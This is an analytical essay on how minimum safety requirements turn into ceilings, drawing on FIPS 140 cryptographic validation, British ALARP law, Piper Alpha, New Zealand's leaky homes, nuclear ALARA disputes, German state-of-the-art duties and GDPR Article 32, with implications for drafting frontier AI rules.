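# Keeping safety standards from becoming ceilings: goal-based rules, scheduled increases, tiers and state-of-the-art duties

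## How a minimum requirement becomes a maximum

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements for a product, service or way of working in enough detail that an outsider can check whether a firm meets them. For example, standards specify how strong a motorcycle helmet must be and how a browser encrypts a connection. Most safety standards contain a minimum, or floor, which is the least a firm must do to claim that it meets the standard (or to sell at all, where a law demands it). Firms are usually free to do more, but quite often they don't. The floor becomes a ceiling when it is, in practice, the most that firms do. This can happen even when everyone who wrote the rule wanted firms to do more.

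### Standards, laws and frontier AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, publishes standards drafted by committees of experts. Many of these experts work for companies that will later have to follow the standards. Europe has three bodies of its own: CEN, CENELEC for electrical equipment and ETSI for telecommunications. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, writes standards for federal computer systems, among many other things.

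A standard has no legal force until a law, regulation or contract refers to it. A law can make a named standard compulsory. It can also set broad goals and presume that firms following a recognised standard meet them unless someone shows otherwise. EU law calls this a presumption of conformity.

Cryptography is a good example of how standards, law and testing fit together. A cryptographic module is the software or hardware inside a product that encrypts data, signs it and generates keys. A joint committee of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, wrote the security requirements for these modules, with four levels of security across 11 areas. NIST then adopted them, explaining that its own standard, FIPS 140-3, refers to the 2012 edition of the ISO/IEC document instead of setting out the requirements itself. A 2002 statute requires US federal agencies to use modules validated to FIPS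 140 wherever they need cryptography to protect sensitive information. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), accredited independent laboratories test the modules, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the laboratories' reports and issue the certificates.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks. Because each round of releases changes which models qualify, a safety rule for frontier AI covers a somewhat different technology every year. Its drafters also lack the long engineering tradition that drafters of a boiler code can draw on. The European Union and some US states have nevertheless begun to write such rules.

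A floor can turn into a ceiling by at least three routes, and they call for different remedies:

- Compliance shields the firm from further consequences, so extra effort earns it nothing.
- Budgets and audits follow the checklist, so nobody in the firm has money or time for work that isn't on it.
- The text stays fixed while threats grow, so a rule that once asked for a lot ends up asking for little, or even gets in the way of improvements.

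### When compliance shields the firm

Suppose that two firms each choose a level of safety, *s*, and that reaching it costs *s*²/2, so every further step costs more than the one before. Accidents cost money as well. The leader's expected liability, meaning the damages it will pay on average, is 80 − 8*s*. The laggard's is 40 − 4*s*. (The leader might simply have more customers to hurt, so that each step of safety saves it 8 where it saves the laggard 4.)

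Each firm picks the level of safety that minimizes the sum of its safety spending and expected damages. For the leader, that sum is *s*²/2 + 80 − 8*s*. A little more safety costs *s* per unit and saves 8 per unit, so the leader adds safety until *s* = 8. There it spends 32 on safety and expects to pay 16 in damages, for a total of 48. By the same reasoning, the laggard stops at 4, where it spends 8 and expects to pay 24, for a total of 32. The average level of safety is 6.

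Now a regulator sets a minimum of 6 and promises that any firm meeting it will owe no damages, a protection lawyers call a safe harbour. A level of 6 costs 18. The laggard climbs from 4 to 6 because doing so cuts its total bill from 32 to 18. The leader drops to 6 because its bill falls from 48 to 18, and staying above 6 would cost more with no benefit to the firm. Both firms end up at 6, and the average is the same as before.

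Average safety is unchanged, but expected harm rises. If liability equals the harm that each firm does, the two firms together did expected harm of 40 before the rule (16 from the leader and 24 from the laggard) and do 48 after it (32 and 16). The leader gave up two steps of safety and the laggard gained two, but each of the leader's steps prevented twice as much harm. Victims also now bear all of the harm themselves.

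| Rule | Leader | Laggard | Average | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum, full liability | 8 | 4 | 6 | 40 |
| Minimum of 6, no liability for firms that comply | 6 | 6 | 6 | 48 |
| Minimum of 6, full liability | 8 | 6 | 7 | 32 |

In the last row, the minimum is the same but liability is left alone. The laggard still has to rise to 6, and the leader has no reason to move, so the leader's drop comes from the shield. A regulator determined to offer a shield could set the minimum at 8, which would keep the leader in place and cost the laggard 32, no more than it was already paying. But the regulator would need to know what the best firm would have done on its own, and the right number changes as soon as safety gets cheaper.

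These figures are invented. Real firms have other reasons to exceed a minimum, such as customers who ask about safety or engineers who care about it, and meeting the minimum rarely protects a firm completely from liability. The leading firm cuts back less on safety when exceeding the minimum still brings some reward.

### When budgets and audits follow the checklist

A firm can also stop at the minimum even when compliance doesn't reduce its liability, because of how large organisations spend money. A security team can justify funds for a requirement by pointing to a deadline and an audit, but for a fix that isn't required it can only point to a risk that may never materialise. Buyers add to this pressure, since most of them can't inspect a product but can easily ask for a certificate.

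Ryan Hurst's July 2026 post *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, on his blog Unmitigated Risk, describes this happening with FIPS 140. Hurst had compiled the public validation records and found that several validated modules rely on U-Boot, a program that starts up many embedded devices. In some of these modules, U-Boot helps verify that the device's firmware is genuine before it runs. Researchers at the security firm Binarly then found previously unknown flaws in the U-Boot code that reads firmware images and verifies their signatures. The cryptography was sound, and the errors were in the ordinary code around it, which a module's certificate does not cover. According to Hurst, procurement staff see the certificate, treat the requirement as met and do not examine the rest of the start-up chain.

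That is one practitioner's account, not a measurement of budgets, and Hurst discloses being an adviser to Binarly. The gap itself is easy to verify because the public records show what each certificate covers.

### When the text stays fixed and threats grow

The previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, dates from 2001. Federal agencies could choose modules certified under it for new systems until 21 September 2026, when those certificates moved to "Historical" status (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies may keep such modules only in existing systems. Twenty-five years is a long time for a computer security rule to stay in use, but the more instructive problem arises over days and weeks, when someone finds a flaw in a certified module.

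The certificate names the vendor, the version the laboratory tested and the test environment. Patching the code creates a different version. NIST explains in *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated 4 December 2026) that the original keeps its validation but the patched version has none. An agency can therefore have a certified module with a known flaw and a patched copy that officially counts as "no protection", because NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* rules treat unvalidated cryptography the same as leaving the data in plain text.

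NIST strongly recommends that agencies patch the flawed version, but leaves the decision to each agency's own risk management. It also urges vendors to submit the new version to a laboratory quickly. The May 2025 edition of NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* contains an expedited procedure for publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. The vendor may change only what the repair requires, and the laboratory tests the parts that the repair affects and runs a set of regression tests, which check whether the change has broken anything else. Once the new version passes, it gains validated status and the old one normally comes off the certificate, some time after the patch made the new version safer.

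OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library, is an example of how the interval affects users. The certificate for version 3.1.2 of its module runs until March 2030. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists a flaw in which the time the module takes to compute one common type of digital signature can leak information. OpenSSL fixed the flaw in version 3.1.8. It suggests that people who have to stay on the validated version avoid using the module for those signatures where an attacker could be running software in the same data centre. Most of the flaws on OpenSSL's list are unrelated to the validated module, so patching does conflict with certification, but less than a raw count of vulnerabilities would suggest.

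In the Unmitigated Risk post *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, Hurst found that 324 of 415 validated modules (78%) had no recorded public update after their first validation. Peter Hesse, commenting on the post, attributed this to incentives, since a vendor that changes the code faces a large bill and a wait of a year or more for a new certificate, and can avoid both by leaving a bug unfixed. The validations were recent, so some modules may have been too new to need an update, and vendors could have shipped patches without seeking certificates for them. The figure measures how rarely the certified version changes, so it doesn't establish how many customers run vulnerable code.

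The same delay holds back improvements other than bug fixes. OpenSSL 3.5, released in April 2025, included ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two algorithms designed to withstand attack by future quantum computers. The certificate for an OpenSSL module with those algorithms came in November 2026, about 19 months later (Hurst 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). By December only 23 of the 854 module records in Hurst's dataset covered either algorithm. Web browsers were already shipping quantum-resistant key exchange to the public, but organisations bound by the federal rule had to wait for a module they were allowed to use, so the minimum requirement was also a maximum for them. A frontier AI developer can replace its leading model more than once in 19 months, so a certificate tied to one tested version would suit that field even less.

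Part of the delay comes from a backlog. FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratory testing in July 2026. FedRAMP (2026) advised providers whose replacement module was stuck in the queue that they could move to it early or stay on the old one, but had to track either choice as an open vulnerability. NIST has also been working on the queue, and *New Publication*, from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, announced a draft on automating the submission and review of test evidence.

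FedRAMP has gone further and changed what counts as compliance. Its January 2025 policy acknowledged that a provider sometimes cannot both use a validated module and avoid known vulnerabilities, and said that FedRAMP generally prefers the patched version in that case (FedRAMP, 2025). Providers that use the patched version must keep evidence that updated major versions go to the validation programme within six months of release, so the patch delays validation but does not replace it. FedRAMP is phasing in new rules between July 2026 and June 2027. Under its *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), a provider may rely on a validated module or on its "update stream", meaning later patches and updates to that module. A cloud provider can therefore install an urgent repair and remain compliant, even though NIST still regards the repaired module as unvalidated. A note of October 2026 excludes any new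 algorithm that arrives in such an update, so quantum-resistant algorithms must still be validated first.

### The drafter's choices

The drafter of a minimum requirement for a fast-moving technology has to decide what the rule should fix. A prescriptive rule names the method or equipment, while a goal-based rule names the result and leaves the method to the firm. A rule can also govern how the firm manages its risks. FIPS 140 validation is very rigid because it attaches to one tested version. To keep the required level rising, the drafter can oblige firms to keep up with the state of the art (the most advanced level that is proven and available), write a timetable of increases and reviews into the rule, or let the best performers set the level. The last option would help a regulator who doesn't know what the best performer can achieve, but firms may then hold back good performance because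 it would raise their future targets.

A single minimum may not suit every firm. The minimum of 6 was hard for the laggard to reach but below the leader's existing level of 8. Drafters usually respond with graded tiers. They must also decide whether a firm may depart from the rule if it publicly gives its reasons, as a vendor with an urgent patch might want to do, and what legal benefit a firm gets from complying. The leader's entire drop to 6 depended on that benefit.

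Some of these choices are already written down for frontier AI. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a state-of-the-art duty. Developers have also published safety frameworks, which are policies that match safeguards to model capabilities, and some US states have built laws around them. Anyone drafting rules now has to choose a combination that suits the field and needs a way to check in a few years whether the minimum requirement is still rising.

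## Choosing what to fix: methods, results or management processes

FIPS 140 validation aged badly because it fixed one tested version of one module. A drafter who wants a rule to last has to fix something that changes more slowly. Under a prescriptive rule for coal mine tunnels, for example, the mine owner must support the roof with a timber prop of a given thickness every two metres. Under a goal-based rule, the owner must keep the roof secure by whatever means. Under a management-based rule, the owner must survey the roof, write a plan for supporting it, follow the plan and keep records for the inspector.

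| Rule | What the firm must do | What the inspector must do | What goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Install the named props | Measure the props | The named method |
| Goal-based | Keep the roof secure | Judge whether it is secure, preferably before it falls | Any number written into the goal |
| Management-based | Survey, plan and follow the plan | Judge the plan and whether miners follow it | The plan, if nobody revises it |

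Prescriptive rules become outdated fastest, because someone has to amend them whenever a better roof prop becomes available. Goals also become outdated if they contain a number. A modern mine might meet a limit on roof falls per year that was demanding a century ago without any extra effort.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) draws on cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and finds that management-based rules can work well where firms differ a lot from one another and the regulator has trouble observing results. In meat processing, for example, an inspector can't see the bacteria on every carcass, but can check that the plant identified where contamination might enter, monitored those points and reacted to bad readings. The drawback is that regulators and firms become much more closely entangled. According to Coglianese and Lazer,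 regulators have to step in at several stages of production, and "good management" is ambiguous.

Drafters also have to decide when to settle the details. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls a legal command a "rule" if lawmakers give it content before people act and a "standard" if a court or agency does so afterwards. (A "standard" in this sense is not a technical standard.) Rules generally cost more to write, while standards cost more each time someone has to interpret them. Suppose that a rule costs 100 to research and 1 to apply in each case, and that a standard costs 10 to write and 4 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after 30 cases. A speed limit reaches 30 cases in an afternoon, but a rule for a handful of AI developers could need rewriting before its thirtieth case, which would cost another 100.

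### What "reasonably practicable" requires

Most British workplace safety law rests on a goal-based duty that sets no numerical limit. Firms must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and specialists call a risk that meets this test ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The legal phrase is older than the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which applied it generally, and its meaning comes from a mining case.

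A fall of rock from the side of an underground roadway killed a miner, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, the state body that ran Britain's mines. According to CASCAIDr's case note *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 imposed an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, and the owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. In 1949 the Court of Appeal said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and must act unless these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

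The test therefore favours safety, because the firm has to prove its case and may have to pay for a measure that costs more than the harm it prevents. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace regulator, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

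Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill ten people, and a new shut-off system would reduce that to 1 in 5,000. Over 25 years, the system would avert 10 × (0.001 − 0.0002) × 25 = 0.2 expected deaths. At £2m per death averted, the benefit is £400,000 before discounting future benefits. If a cost is grossly disproportionate when it exceeds three times the benefit, the firm must install the system at any price up to £1.2m.

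The current figure in HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* is £2,264,000 per fatal injury in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial. That raises the benefit to £452,800 and the limit to about £1.36m. HSE publishes the figure mainly for judging proposed policies, and it has no official multiplier to go with it. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE lists only rules of thumb, which its nuclear inspectors took from evidence to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station:

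| People at risk | Multiplier | Most the firm must spend to avert 0.2 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Public, low risk | 2 | £905,600 |
| Workers | up to 3 | £1,358,400 |
| Public, high risk | 10 | £4,528,000 |

The estimate of how often accidents happen can matter more than the multiplier, which gets most of the attention from lawyers. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites, warns that such estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the shut-off system really averts 0.02 deaths, the limit for workers drops to about £136,000, and if it averts 2, the limit rises to £13.6m. The firm usually supplies these estimates, along with the costs, and it saves money if the accident looks rare and the remedy looks expensive. That is a good reason for HSE's position that a cost-benefit analysis can't be the whole argument or be used to undercut established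 good practice.

The duty can become stricter without an amendment. At £2m, the shut-off system costs more than the limit for workers, so the law doesn't require it. If a cheaper design cuts the price to £1.3m, the same law does. HSE tells inspectors that firms have a continuing duty to review their controls as technology advances, although fitting a new measure to an old plant may still cost too much.

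### How good practice can become the ceiling

Most firms never do this sum and instead follow what HSE calls relevant good practice, meaning controls that it has recognised as satisfying the law in a particular kind of case. HSE decides this by consensus, after talking to employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. A firm may use other measures if it can show that they control the risk at least as well.

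HSE formally treats good practice as the minimum in its major-hazard guidance. A firm that follows fully adequate good practice doesn't have to weigh the costs and risks again, but it still has the legal duty and must show that the practice is relevant and up to date.

HSE's general advice to its staff is more relaxed. A few firms may adopt stricter controls, but HSE tells inspectors not to enforce those controls on others until it has evaluated and recognised them as good practice. It also accepts that a firm may drop back from a higher standard it set for itself to one that meets the test. This is very close to the leader in the earlier example falling from 8 to 6, except that here the regulator says in advance that it's fine. (The major-hazard guidance is stricter and treats relaxing a control as exceptional.)

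So although the duty is open-ended, it tends to rise only as fast as HSE recognises new good practice, and the firms that will have to pay for that practice help form the consensus on it. The duty demands more where no recognised practice exists, as with a new technology. The firm then has to follow any good practice that partly applies, look for further measures and presume that it should adopt them.

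### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and 167 people died. Workers on the day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift didn't know the valve was missing and started the pump after another pump failed. The operator, Occidental, had a permit system that should have prevented this, but a government inspector had visited weeks earlier without discovering how badly the system worked.

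Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, recommended moving away from detailed requirements for equipment. Regulations made in 1992 instead required each operator to submit a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the operator has identified and controlled the major hazards. HSE had to accept the case before the installation could operate. The safety case combines a management process with a goal, because the operator has to analyse its own hazards and show that the remaining risk is low enough. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a note for chemical sites that it has since withdrawn, reduced the operator's task to two questions, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?", and an operator following a checklist never has to answer the second.

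It is hard to tell how much the new regime improved safety. No fire or explosion on a British offshore installation has since killed nearly as many people as Piper Alpha, but disasters of that size were always rare, so their absence proves little. Leaks of oil and gas happen often enough to count, and reported leaks fell over the following decades. However, HSE only began recording them systematically in October 1992, at about the time the regime changed, so there is no good baseline. The government had also introduced a prescriptive rule in 1989 that required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines. Gas from pipelines had fed the fire on Piper Alpha, so that rule may deserve a fair amount of the credit for any improvement.

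There is also evidence that safety cases can decay into paperwork. Between 2004 and 2007, more than a decade after safety cases became compulsory, HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations and found widespread weaknesses in the maintenance of safety-critical equipment. Equipment can deteriorate even when the regulator has accepted the safety case. In the nuclear industry, the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) describes safety cases as excessively detailed and as tools for regulatory compliance. It calls for concise ones that operators themselves understand, not ones that consultancies write "to tick boxes for regulators". Companies can direct their budgets to paperwork under a management-based rule, just as they can direct them to meeting a checklist.

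The inquiry found that an inspector checking hardware could miss a broken system for handing over work. The shift to the safety case did address that failure, but I would not treat the safety case as proven on this record.

### New Zealand's leaky homes

*Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces laws that state a result and leave the method open back at least to the Code of Hammurabi. Under that code, a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner faced death, however he had built it. New Zealand tried a less severe version with its Building Act 1991.

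The building code that followed required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause damage, and structures generally had to last at least 50 years. Builders could follow an officially approved method or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another method would meet the code. During the 1990s, many built houses with smooth plaster-like cladding, little or no roof overhang and untreated timber frames. Water got behind the cladding and couldn't drain or dry out, so the frames rotted. In 2009, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the problem affected about 42,000 homes, with a plausible range of 22,000 to 89,000, and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

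The goal of having walls keep the rain out was sound. But a wall can take years to fail, and by then the company that built it may no longer exist, which weakens the threat of liability. Councils and certifiers therefore had to predict whether an unfamiliar design would work, and they often lacked the evidence or the expertise to do it. Private certifiers also depended on builders for business. A change to the timber standard made things worse by removing the preservative treatment that had given older houses some margin for error.

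New Zealand responded by passing a new Building Act in 2004, issuing more detailed official methods for keeping water out, requiring treated timber, and tightening control over who could approve and carry out building work. It kept the performance-based code, which suggests that choosing a goal was less of a mistake than relying on it when no one could check compliance before the damage was done.

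### When an open-ended duty overshoots

Leaky homes show a goal delivering too little, but nuclear regulators face the opposite complaint, that their goal demands too much. For about 50 years, US rules have required nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. McDermott (2026) explains in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that dose limits set the maximum exposure and ALARA requires users to stay below it where they reasonably can.

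Critics object that the push to lower doses has no obvious end. US regulators estimate the danger of low doses with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. On that assumption, every further reduction has some benefit, so only the word "reasonably" limits the duty. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey called ALARA "a fair idea" but said that in practice it forced companies into increasingly stringent measures and that people disagreed about what counted as reasonable.

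In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider both ALARA and the model behind it. The order said that they "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results", the American Institute of Physics reported. Idaho National Laboratory then published a report that favoured dropping ALARA and raising the dose limits. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping ALARA but keeping the limits (NRC, 2026). Facilities would instead follow a "graded approach", taking stricter precautions as doses approach the limit. The comment period ended on 31 August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

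In a similar British dispute, Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, blamed risk aversion on a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success", and said that near-monopoly operators have little financial reason to challenge excessive demands. The UK government accepted this diagnosis, giving the example of a regulator's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's dose from nuclear sites. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times as much.

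Britain has chosen a different remedy from the American one. It is keeping the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits and the duty itself, and plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry. *A proportionate approach to health and safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, goes further and argues for a test of plain proportionality. The UK Supreme Court remarked in 2011 that gross disproportion was an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. Burges Salmon had lobbied for the change to plain proportionality and says that Fingleton's taskforce adopted substantively the same test. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that some of the promised clarifications on risk were over 90 days late by the end of September 2026.

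Defenders of the open-ended duty have decent replies. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* points out that the NRC concedes in its own proposal that "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative model exists at this time". Without a better model, it is hard to be confident that doses below the limit do no harm. In Britain, Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government's reforms rest on assumption instead of evidence and play down safety risks. The obvious worry in the US is that doses will rise towards the limits once the duty to reduce them is gone. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the commission is not lowering the bar, and the agency is counting on its remaining rules and industry practice to keep doses down.

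The critics' complaint does show that an open-ended duty can keep a requirement rising, which FIPS 140 did not do. The British remedy looks better suited to preserving that advantage. With a multiplier written into law, the firm and the inspector would know where spending may stop, and that point would still move as safety measures got cheaper. Removing ALARA leaves a fixed limit and a set of precautions near it. If average doses rise over the next few years, firms will have started to treat the limit as all that is required, allowing doses closer to it than they used to.

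### Starting with principles and adding detail later

Frontier AI has little recognised good practice, and its accident record is too short to estimate how often accidents happen. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators in this position should start with high-level principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure, and probably become more specific over time. It adds that some requirements could be specific from the start, and that the right level of detail can vary between safety practices.

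Their case assumes that the risks change quickly and nobody understands them well, that safety practices are young, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Developers' incentives also diverge from the public interest, so the proposal includes close oversight by regulators and third parties and urgent work to build the regulator's expertise. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably prefer more detailed rules.

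The weakest point is combining two of those assumptions: that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that they are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They may well be better at assessing, since it's easier to find a hole in someone else's plan than to write the plan. But assessors can still miss the faults that matter, as the Piper Alpha inspector and New Zealand's certifiers did. If oversight arrives years after the principles, developers will in effect decide for themselves what "safe" means.

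The later move to specific rules carries the opposite risk. If a regulator requires one named test for dangerous capabilities, every developer has a reason to do no more than pass it. The test may also become too easy, or miss an ability that appeared after it was designed. The specific rules, which were supposed to reflect the field's maturity, would then turn the standard back into a ceiling.

Whether that happens depends largely on whether the drafter keeps the original principle in force. If the specific rule replaces the principle, a developer only has to pass the test, but if the principle still applies, the developer must also deal with any serious danger it knows of that the test doesn't cover. HSE's major-hazard guidance takes the second approach, treating good practice as a minimum alongside a further duty that always applies. HSE's general guidance shows how easily this approach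 weakens once inspectors agree not to ask for more than good practice.

A drafter can also choose which details to write into the rules first. A deadline for reporting a serious incident, a list of people to notify and a requirement to keep test records should remain useful for several generations of models. The tests and safeguards will go out of date sooner, so they belong in guidance that the regulator can revise quickly, and developers should be required to say when that guidance no longer fits.

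The reasonably-practicable test would be harder to carry over. There is no credible estimate of how many deaths a safeguard averts, so the multiplication can't be done, and an inspector would probably fall back on comparing one developer with another. A duty to keep up with the state of the art makes that comparison explicit.

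## Writing a duty to keep up with the state of the art

A state-of-the-art duty ties a firm's obligations to the best working techniques it could obtain today. When those techniques improve, the firm has to reconsider its own, even if nobody has amended the law. EU laws on medical devices, machinery, radio equipment and data security all use the phrase, but none gives it a standard definition. According to Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, legislators deliberately leave it open to allow for later improvements. German lawyers usually interpret the phrase by starting from a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor.

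### Kalkar and the three-step ladder

In December 1972, German authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology, and an appeal court doubted that parliament could regulate such a serious matter in such vague terms. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the clause and distinguished three formulas for tying legal requirements to technology, which lawyers now rank by strictness.

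| Formula in the law | What the firm must use | What a court must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Techniques that have stood the test of practice and that most experts accept | What most practitioners think |
| State of the art | The most effective techniques available, even if most of the trade has not adopted them | Which advanced techniques really work, where technicians may disagree |
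| State of science and technology | The precautions that the latest scientific knowledge calls for, even if nobody can build them yet | What the science shows, including where it is unsettled |

Suppose most chemical plants use a gas detector that reacts in 30 seconds. A few successfully use a newer model that reacts in five. A university laboratory has shown that a sensor could detect a leak before it starts, but nobody makes one. The "generally accepted rules" standard requires the 30-second detector, and the "state of the art" standard requires the five-second one. Under the "state of science and technology" standard, if the research showed that the laboratory sensor was a necessary precaution, the plant would have to install one or be refused a licence.

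Courts presume that a published technical standard, such as one from the German standards body DIN, reflects the generally accepted rules unless someone shows otherwise. That presumption doesn't extend to the state of the art, so a firm that proves only that it followed a published standard hasn't proved that it reached the state of the art. The Constitutional Court recognized that majority opinion lags behind developing technology. A reference to the state of the art avoids this lag but makes the facts harder to establish, because a judge can't settle the question just by finding out what most experts think. Germany's emissions statute helps somewhat by requiring authorities to consider especially comparable processes that have already succeeded in operation, so a handful of working plants might be enough evidence.

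For nuclear power, parliament had chosen the state of science and technology as the standard. *Constitution and laws*, from Germany's environment ministry (BMUV), quotes the court as allowing a licence only where damage to life, health and property is practically ruled out. The court accepted some residual risk, but held that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the possible harm gets worse.

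The judges also answered the complaint about vagueness. They wrote that fixing a safety standard through rigid rules "would be regression at the expense of safety", and that people must tolerate some legal uncertainty if the alternative is impractical regulation or none. They considered the executive better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting the safety measures. This is a good argument for open wording, but it came from a licensing system in which officials had to decide what the words meant before the reactor could run. Most firms under a state-of-the-art duty have no official to settle the meaning for them in advance.

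The ladder has spread beyond Germany. A legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, found the same three types of clause in EU and Swiss law. It defines the state of the art as technology that firms can use under economically acceptable conditions, whereas Schmitz treats the state of the art as purely objective and considers cost separately. The difference affects what a firm has to admit. If cost is part of the definition, a firm can call an expensive technique "not state of the art" and stop there. If cost is separate, the firm has to concede that something better exists and then explain why it didn't buy it, which gives an inspector much more to work with. (The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its own, more demanding definition.)

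### What Article 32 of the GDPR requires

Article 32 (*Security of processing*) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) probably contains the most widely applicable state-of-the-art duty. It has applied since May 2018 and binds both controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle data for them. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and its version of Article 32 is nearly identical.

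Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take technical and organisational measures that achieve "a level of security appropriate to the risk". In deciding what is appropriate, they must take into account the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. Because the state of the art is only one of these factors, the article does not oblige every firm to use the best technique.

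For example, a bakery might keep 300 email addresses for a newsletter, while a hospital keeps the medical records of 300,000 patients. Both can find analysts on the market to watch their networks around the clock. The state of the art is the same for both, because it doesn't depend on who is buying. But the bakery can reasonably decide that the cost of this monitoring is out of all proportion to the harm a leaked mailing list could do, while the hospital would struggle to justify the same conclusion about its patient records.

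The risk in this calculation is to the people whose data the firm holds, so a leak of psychiatric records counts in full even if it would cost the clinic nothing. But Article 32 has no equivalent of Britain's "grossly disproportionate" test, which favours safety when risk is weighed against cost. Neither the article nor any official multiplier sets the point at which a measure would cost the bakery too much.

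Germany's IT Security Act of 2015 set a firmer duty by requiring operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and waterworks, to maintain a minimum level of security corresponding to the state of the art. Even under this duty, operators don't have to take measures whose expense would be disproportionate to the consequences of a failure. But a waterworks has to justify falling short of the state of the art, whereas the bakery only has to show that it considered it.

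The duty also continues after the firm has installed its measures. Article 32 lists regular testing among the measures that may be appropriate. Article 25, on building data protection into the design of a system, is more explicit. It requires the firm to consider the state of the art both when it chooses its methods and while it processes the data. This wording is useful for drafters to copy, because without it a firm could argue that a system that was excellent when it was bought remains lawful for as long as it runs.

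Approved codes of conduct and certificates can help a firm demonstrate compliance, but they are not a safe harbour like the one in the earlier example. In the EU text, following one may serve as "an element" in demonstrating compliance. In August 2025 the UK replaced those words with "a means of demonstrating" it, which sounds slightly more generous. Under either version the certificate is only evidence, and a certified firm can still lose a case. Schmitz adds that certification schemes have to check whether the firm is keeping up with technological progress, since the duty changes over time and a certificate that records only what was true on the day of the audit is weak evidence of later compliance.

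### How TeleTrusT rates a security measure

A firm trying to apply Article 32 still needs to know what the state of the art is. TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, has published a guideline on this since 2016, most recently in 2025. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, cooperated on the English version, as it announced in *What is "state of the art" in IT security?*. The guideline has no legal force, but the law firm Clyde & Co reports in *Recalibrating IT security* (2025) that auditors, buyers and supervisors often refer to it, and expects authorities and courts to rely on it.

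The guideline defines the state of the art as the best-performing security measure on the market for achieving the legal objective. Its authors then place each technical measure on a chart with two axes, recognition by experts and proof in practice. The 2025 edition still classifies measures on those two axes, according to a newsletter by the security procurement firm CyberCompare. Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023), who wrote the previous edition, set out the procedure behind the chart:

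1. Someone proposes a measure on a standard form, describing the threat, how the measure works and what it protects.
2. Security experts rate it anonymously on an online platform. They answer questions about recognition and about practice, choosing among three answers that correspond to the three steps of the ladder, and must justify each choice.
3. The organisers convert the answers into points and average them, which gives the measure its place on the chart.
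4. A panel discusses the result and either accepts the entry or rejects it with reasons, in which case the proposer can revise it and try again.

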